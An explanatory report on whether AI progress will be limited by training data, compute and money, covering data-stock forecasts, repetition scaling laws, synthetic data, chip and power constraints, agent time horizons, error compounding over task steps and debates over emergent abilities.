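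To date the moment when a single training run would use the whole stock, they combined two projections. One extended the past growth of training sets. The other projected training compute and worked out how much text that much compute would call for. Their 80% interval for full use was 2026 to 2032. (Using text doesn't destroy it, so "running out" means only that the next model can't have more.)

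The date also depends on how much companies overtrain their models, which means training them on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. A company with many users may prefer to overtrain a small model because smaller models cost less to run. Meta overtrained one version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock by 2027, and a factor of 100 would do so by 2025.

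In an earlier version of the forecast, published in 2022, the same group wrongly predicted that companies would have used all high-quality text by 2024. Its count was reasonably accurate for the training methods of the time, but it assumed that about half of high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could be even better, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold, and that models could train on the same text several times, which raised it another two to five times.

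In 2026, companies that publish their training-set sizes were still well under 300 trillion tokens. The Llama 2 figure comes from Meta, the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 figures come from *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), and the latest two come from the developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
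| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | More than 32 trillion |
| K2-Horizon (four of its six models) | 2026 | 22 trillion, with about 10 trillion of them synthetic |

DeepSeek-V4's training set is about a ninth of the central estimate and a third of the low one. From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V4, training sets grew about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, they grew only about 1.4-fold a year, which would delay that point until 2032. Both dates are within Epoch AI's range, so the forecast looks reasonable so far. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be using much more text than the companies in the table.

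The shortage comes much earlier for some languages and subjects. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Specialist knowledge is scarce in every language. Ordinary web pages contain little expert material on medicine, law or precision manufacturing, according to the Chinese newspaper report *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026).

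If the amount of training text stopped growing, making models bigger would still improve them for a while. With *D* fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the original Chinchilla formula stays at 0.036, so the loss could not fall below about 1.73 however large the model was. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that enlarging the model alone could give gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in training compute, divided well between model size and data, before progress levelled off.

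### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to go through it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes, and fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth:

Effective data = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, and *R* is the number of passes after the first. *R*\* is a constant, about 15 in the experiments, that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. For four passes, *R* is 3, so the exponential is e^(−0.2), or 0.819. The effective data is *U* × (1 + 15 × 0.181), or about 3.7 times the unique text. Four passes over a text are therefore nearly as good as one pass over four times as much fresh text.

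| Passes | Worth, as a multiple of the unique text | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.0 | 0 |

In one direct test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times over. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Partly because of this result, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the data stock, so multiplying 300 trillion by 3.7 would count the benefit of repeating data twice.

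In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which researchers call overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with limited text but unlimited compute. They noted that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute companies use for pretraining grows fourfold. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens. With ordinary methods, both more passes over the data and bigger models eventually made the loss worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

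Two old techniques fixed much of this. One is weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling a model's parameters towards zero throughout training. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With the right setting, bigger models were always better, and the loss approached a limit of 3.43 as they grew.

The other technique was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat that limit of 3.43, the best result predicted for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimated that the two techniques together could match the ordinary method's best result with 5.17 times less text. This saving is in addition to any gain from repeated passes, which the ordinary method already included. Running many models at once takes a lot of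 computing power, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit.

They also tried further training on mathematical web pages, where 4 billion tokens gave a better result than the usual method got from 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

Two teams published laws in 2026 that describe repetition more accurately. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated tokens as fresh and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is a constant × *R* × *N*/*U*, so it grows with the number of repeats (*R*) and with the size of the model (*N*) relative to the amount of unique text (*U*). Under the full law, the best choice beyond a certain compute budget is a larger model trained for fewer passes.

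They tested this advice by training the model that each law predicted would be best, with 500 million unique tokens and the same compute budget. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better.

| Law | Recommended parameters | Recommended passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

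Strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, which helps to explain why Kim and colleagues needed so much of it.

In Qin and colleagues' scaling law, repeated text is worth less when the model is larger or has more text per parameter. When they extended the law to bigger models, the popular rule of four passes held only for models of about 3 billion parameters with roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and larger models should make fewer passes. Leading developers would therefore gain less from repeating text, because their models are far larger. But Qin and colleagues trained no model above 600 million parameters, and the largest K2-Horizon model has more than 600 times that number.

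Other measured savings are smaller or apply only to part of the text. Xu and colleagues hid random tokens from the model in an extra training step. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small special collection, such as German text or mathematics, with plenty of fresh general text. The model could usefully be trained on the special collection 15 to 20 times, because the general text kept the model from overfitting.

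Sedova and colleagues also found that selecting training data too strictly can make a model worse. By the end of a long training run, a model trained on the top 10% of web pages, excluding the best 1%, had a loss of 2.33, while one trained repeatedly on only the best 1% had a higher loss of 2.80.

### Did pretraining hit a wall?

Several prominent people argued in late 2024 that AI development had already reached the limit. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of data was not. He named agents, synthetic data and longer computation when models answer as possible successors. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, paraphrases a keynote in which he compared the internet to a gold mine that developers had nearly emptied.

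Bloomberg and The Information also reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's expectations, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026) summarises these reports, but it was written by an AI model and is weak evidence on the details.

Musk went further, saying in a livestream that AI training had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). Taken literally, that was wrong, because Llama 3's training set in 2024 was about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock, and DeepSeek later trained on twice as much data as Llama 3.

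Sutskever's claim was more careful and has held up better. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, concludes that the shortage of good web text did hold progress back in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. Pretraining hasn't ended, but the data has changed. Pretraining still took most of the compute for K2-Horizon in 2026, and almost half of the tokens in the model's main training set were synthetic.

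A shortage of data may not have been the main reason that pretraining runs stopped growing so quickly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the change to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, and describes the result as a pause. If that is right, people who saw a slowdown in late 2024 were right about it but wrong about its cause. The cause matters for forecasting because companies can overcome a shortage of chips by buying more, which they can't do with internet-scale data.

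Reasoning models became a new source of gains just as the gains from pretraining were weakening. The mathematical results of 2026 show that anyone who expected the slowdown in pretraining to halt AI progress was badly wrong. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining could have been right about it and still missed most of what happened.

People still make this claim. Constantin (*Stanford AI100 report*, November 2026) reported that the AI100 study had found scaling to be hitting limits. Nobody will be able to score that claim without a measure and a date. There is some evidence against its strongest version, that the scaling laws have broken down. Four K2-Horizon models of quite different sizes and designs, each trained on 22 trillion tokens, followed almost the same loss curve once the developers had adjusted for scale.

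### Ways round the shortage

Synthetic data is training text written by an AI model. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. The K2-Horizon developers have since used it on a large scale, including worked solutions to mathematics problems, explanations of code, plans, games and rewritten web pages.

The best-known danger of training on synthetic text is model collapse. In a study published in *Nature*, researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappeared first, and within a few generations the models were producing nonsense. 아시아경제 compares this to photocopying a photocopy. This is a strong reason not to replace human text with synthetic text, but developers usually combine the two. Forethought notes that models trained only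 on synthetic data often do worse than those trained on mixtures that include some human writing.

A more practical problem is that synthetic text may add little new information. Qin and colleagues had a small model rewrite each document up to 16 times, in formats such as tables or questions and answers. They found that training on the rewrites worked better than repeating the original text for small models with little data, but predicted almost no benefit for models with at least 7 billion parameters and plenty of data. Another study they cite found that training was five to ten times faster when about 30% of the text was rewritten. Both results could be true, because a method can speed up learning without raising the limit on how much a model can learn from the text. A stronger model could also write more useful material than the small one Qin and colleagues used.

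Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks reduces the need for human text further. The K2-Horizon developers trained five specialist versions of their largest model this way, for skills such as searching and using tools, then merged them into one. Because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, this method can teach a model to do things no person has demonstrated.

The method needs results that a program can check. According to Forethought, skills learned this way also seem to transfer only modestly to other kinds of work, so developers may have to build tasks for each part of a job separately.

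Companies can also pay people to produce data the web lacks. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build example financial models. Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data, was valued at more than $3.5 billion in 2026 after its revenue grew 18-fold in a year, according to 姚. Its method reduces the number of records experts must label by hand. For a cancer hospital in New York, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, checked them against 3,200 records they had labelled themselves, and used a program to apply the rules to the rest. The resulting model was right 93% of the time.

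However, experts are expensive, and a model can't learn from their examples how to outperform them. Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve beyond expert level, because developers will no longer be able to copy existing skills.

Private messages would add a great deal of text, but Villalobos and colleagues doubted that companies could use them on a large scale, because of legal problems and because rival firms hold them. Images and video are also plentiful, and LeCun argues that AI needs them however much text is available, since children learn from the physical world and not from trillions of words.

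The most ambitious answer is to find a learning method that needs far less data, as human learning does. Forethought argues that AI systems able to do AI research could discover one without leaving the data centre. A model trained on chess transfers badly to Go, but the same learning method can master both games, so a better method found on virtual tasks would probably work on real ones too. Such AI systems don't exist yet, and Forethought identifies an obstacle. Today's models learned current techniques partly from millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that people had written. No such material will exist for a technique that AI has just invented, so a model that still learns slowly from a few examples may struggle to use its own discovery.

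## Limits on computing power

A developer with enough data still needs the computing power to train on it. The compute in a training run is the product of four factors:

Training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × running time

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company runs 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips fall short of their top speed partly because they wait for data from memory or from each other, and better software can shorten the wait. In a round of industry speed tests published in November 2026, software tuning alone made the same Nvidia hardware 20% to 85% faster, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. But no chip can exceed 100% of its top speed, so raising that percentage can't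 drive growth for long.

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's estimates for the other three factors in leading models since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.7 times as many chips, ran them 1.5 times as long, and bought chips 1.4 times as fast. Together, these gains multiplied compute by about 3.6 a year.

Small changes in yearly growth make a large difference over time. A thousandfold increase takes five years at fourfold annual growth (4⁵ = 1,024) and ten at twofold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The next table applies the same calculation to Epoch AI's three factors.

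| What happens | Yearly growth | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors keep growing | 3.6-fold | 5 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 2.4-fold | 8 years |
| The number of chips stops growing | 2.1-fold | 9 years |
| Only chip speed keeps growing | 1.4-fold | 21 years |

The length of training runs will probably be the first factor to stop growing, because a model trained for a year would rely on outdated algorithms by the time it was finished. Epoch AI expects this could slow the overall growth in computing power after 2027, unless developers use more chips to compensate.

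Companies also need chips for work other than their largest training runs. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the R&D share had gone to experiments, not to final training runs. If a company's total compute quadruples but the share used for its largest training run halves, that run only doubles in size.

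In 2026, user demand put more pressure on that share. Anthropic began in March to limit access at busy times, and OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*.

### How fast compute is growing

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI Chip Users explorer, data on the largest data centres, and *AI scaling*.

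| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's electrical capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 3-fold |
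| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | 4-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

The first three rows are consistent, since spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar buys about five times the compute. But the fivefold figure is the least certain in the table for recent models, because there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

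Training compute has grown twice as fast as chip sales, and it can't do so indefinitely. For now, the leading companies can outgrow the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though these signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long leading labs can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows. If Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the chip industry does.

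### A 2024 forecast of the limits

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Possible limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
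| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for data to move through and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint, followed by chips. It based its power estimate on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which needed about 27 megawatts to train. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

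The electricity forecast looks cautious so far. It said a single site would likely have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts. A larger site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its top speed, it could repeat the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, in about ten days. OpenAI forecasts that it will have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, so its planned capacity could cover a 6-gigawatt run.

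Local politics may slow data-centre construction more than a shortage of power stations does. According to one count cited by Hindustan Times, opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025.

AI processors became scarce before electricity did. To make one, manufacturers mount the computing chip beside stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shortages of packaging and memory limited production in 2025, while there were enough computing chips. In June 2026, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reported that both shortages were getting worse. An analyst told Hindustan Times that there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction, and the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by about 30% in half a year.

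By October 2026, the bank Morgan Stanley was warning that companies were buying chips they might lack the electricity to run, according to Okaz's *الرقائق.. تصطدم بجدار الكهرباء* (2026). Shortages of chips and electricity can exist at once, because a company may have spare power in one place and idle chips in another.

None of this refutes the forecast for 2030. It allowed for 100 million H100-equivalents in a single company's training run, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total merely doubled every year, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, and a training run of that size would use less than a sixth of them.

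The time data takes to move also limits training, but this limit is further off. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. Each step takes some minimum time, however many chips share the work. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, further increases help little. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of this limit is still 15 times the size of the training run it thought feasible.

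Engineers have also found ways to hide some of the delay. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia tripled a training system from 4,096 to 12,288 chips and kept 98.2% of the ideal speed, mainly by sending data while the chips were still calculating. But Colossus 2 has about 550,000 chips, so the test doesn't show that the method works at the largest scale.

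### Who will pay for it?

The 2024 study left open whether companies would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and money now looks like the most serious limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending by the five biggest builders was on course to exceed, by the third quarter, what their operations brought in.

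Suppose spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. If chips provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year to keep compute growing fourfold. It would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or six to seven percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

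Signs of financial strain have already appeared. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, paid $846 million in interest in one quarter of 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. In the same article, Altman warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same future orders from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. He would benefit from cheaper chips, but his companies' suppliers would suffer if he is right.

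### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of the effect on time horizons. It has three main assumptions:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and compute is what limits the experiments. More researchers, human or AI, would not help.
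3. Final training runs and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's R&D compute.

From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates. Given the assumptions, the growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute on a logarithmic scale. For example, suppose compute grows fourfold a year and time horizons double every seven months. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate halves, so time horizons double every 14 months.

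Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used similar methods across several sizes. Time horizons rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It puts a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

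The model's dates are already outdated because it started from the old doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts the doubling time in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could already handle tasks of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or one year at the recent pace and two at the old one. At either pace, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% success by about the time the slowdown was due to start, so the model is more relevant to later milestones.

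The AI Futures Project found a smaller effect. If progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in compute and research staff taken into account, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, a delay of six months to a year.

### Have the largest training runs stopped growing?

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. If so, growth in the size of the largest training runs, one of the steadiest trends in AI, had paused.

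According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until late 2024 developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. The methods behind reasoning models then made later training far more useful. Epoch AI illustrates this roughly: $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training with the new methods matched the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training with the old ones. Epoch AI argues that this let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run for GPT-5, and that competition left the company little time to try the new methods on a bigger one.

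Larger training runs were physically possible. The largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). In three months, it could perform more than 10²⁷ operations, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Companies used their chips for other work that they thought was more valuable.

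The AI Futures Project said its uncertainty was extremely wide, because the leading companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a 2026 model, probably Claude Mythos 5. If that is right, growth has resumed after the pause, but more slowly than before. The training run would be only 2.6 times the size of Grok 4's, an increase that takes seven months at fivefold annual growth.

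It is also unclear what counts as a model's training compute. A company can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's. The AI Futures Project also doubts, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that a single figure for training compute still determines how capable a model is.

### Can better algorithms replace compute?

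AI improved quickly while the largest training runs apparently stopped growing. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The LessWrong post on time horizons treats this as evidence that algorithms can substitute for compute. Over two years, doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes time horizons about ten times as long, and companies achieved this without increasing their compute any faster than before.

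But their compute was still increasing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, and its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Better algorithms usually come from experiments, which need chips. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about this, a compute slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, however, METR's researchers expected companies to make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms.

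Some of the recent gains also came from a one-time opportunity to scale up reasoning training. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for this training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and each further tenfold increase would then require a much larger total budget. Both Epoch AI and the LessWrong post predicted that this source of rapid growth would run out within a year or two.

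The events of 2025 are good evidence that AI can improve without larger final training runs, but weak evidence that it can improve as fast without more total compute, because no leading company has yet had to try. Even if spending on compute stopped growing, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly. The same budget would keep adding to the stock of chips for years, the chips would get better, and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had.

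## Chains of steps, thresholds and the slowest part of a job

Developers add data and computing power fairly steadily, yet AI often goes from failing at a task to doing it well within a year or so. This is partly because most useful tasks are chains of steps, and a small improvement in each step can make a large difference to the whole chain.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length of chain that the model completes half the time:

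*n* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

At 99% accuracy, *n* is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, so half a percentage point doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete in a row. Per-step accuracy can therefore seem to level off near 100% while the length of tasks a model can finish keeps doubling. Someone who tested models only on 100-step tasks would see almost no progress until per-step accuracy passed 95%, and then very rapid progress.

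The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before.) Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue for optimism, since small gains in accuracy can greatly improve performance on long tasks.

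A model that can recover from mistakes can complete longer chains. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of those mistakes, only 0.5% of steps ruin the task, and the chain doubles to 138 steps even though the model makes mistakes just as often. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed attempts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that newer models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it.

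### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that answered without written working, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

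The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Models learn in pretraining to continue a text in the way it began, so a record full of errors probably makes further errors more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models didn't, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

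The researchers then measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80% success. The last column shows the accuracy per step that the simple formula would require.

| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These models would score almost the same on a test of single additions, although one could handle a chain 18 times as long as another could. The result may not apply to ordinary work, where an agent also has to choose its steps and can often undo a mistake.

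### Does the failure rate stay constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's software tasks, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. He suggested that an AI agent has about the same chance of failing in each minute. If so, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

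This would let forecasters work out time horizons at any success rate. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

The measured 80% horizons were shorter than this, at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. People didn't fit the pattern either. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6%, but that is the figure for six hours.)

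Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that the rate fell for every model, and faster for people. Ord accepted this and dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026. With the rate of decline he gives as typical for AI agents, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds, rather than the 14 minutes implied by a constant rate. But Hamilton's curve fits the data only about as well as METR's, and Ord notes that the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

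The failure rate may seem to fall with task length only because tasks differ in difficulty, even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. An agent would complete 28% of four-hour tasks. If the overall failure rate were constant, it would complete 28% of 28%, or 8%, of eight-hour tasks. Instead it would complete 13%, because nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completed would be easy ones.

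Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't rule this out, but that repeated attempts at the same task can help. If a model has a 50% chance of solving every task of a certain length, it will succeed on both of two attempts at a task 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, it will succeed on both attempts 50% of the time. The rate of double successes therefore shows how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks.

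Zhao found no good evidence in METR's repeated runs that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the evidence suggested that the rate rises. In the newer data, this result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate could also mean only that longer tasks are harder per minute. Testing agents on the same task at several lengths would help settle the question. Until someone does this, forecasts of 50% horizons deserve much more trust than forecasts of the 99% reliability that many employers would want.

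### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known claim about sudden jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters.

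Such jumps can mislead forecasters. On a test called Word in Context, for example, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested trying a different kind of network. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without a major change in design.

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied that most of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. A model that adds large numbers usually gets credit only if every digit is right, so its score on five-digit answers is its accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power.

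| Accuracy per digit | Five-digit answers marked right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. More test questions showed that even the small models scored slightly above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking. The team also produced artificial "emergence" in image-processing networks by marking them more harshly.

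Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps were on tests where partial credit makes no sense. *Mirage* addresses this objection for multiple-choice tests by scoring the probability that the model gives to the right option. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tried this on two such tests and still found no improvement until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

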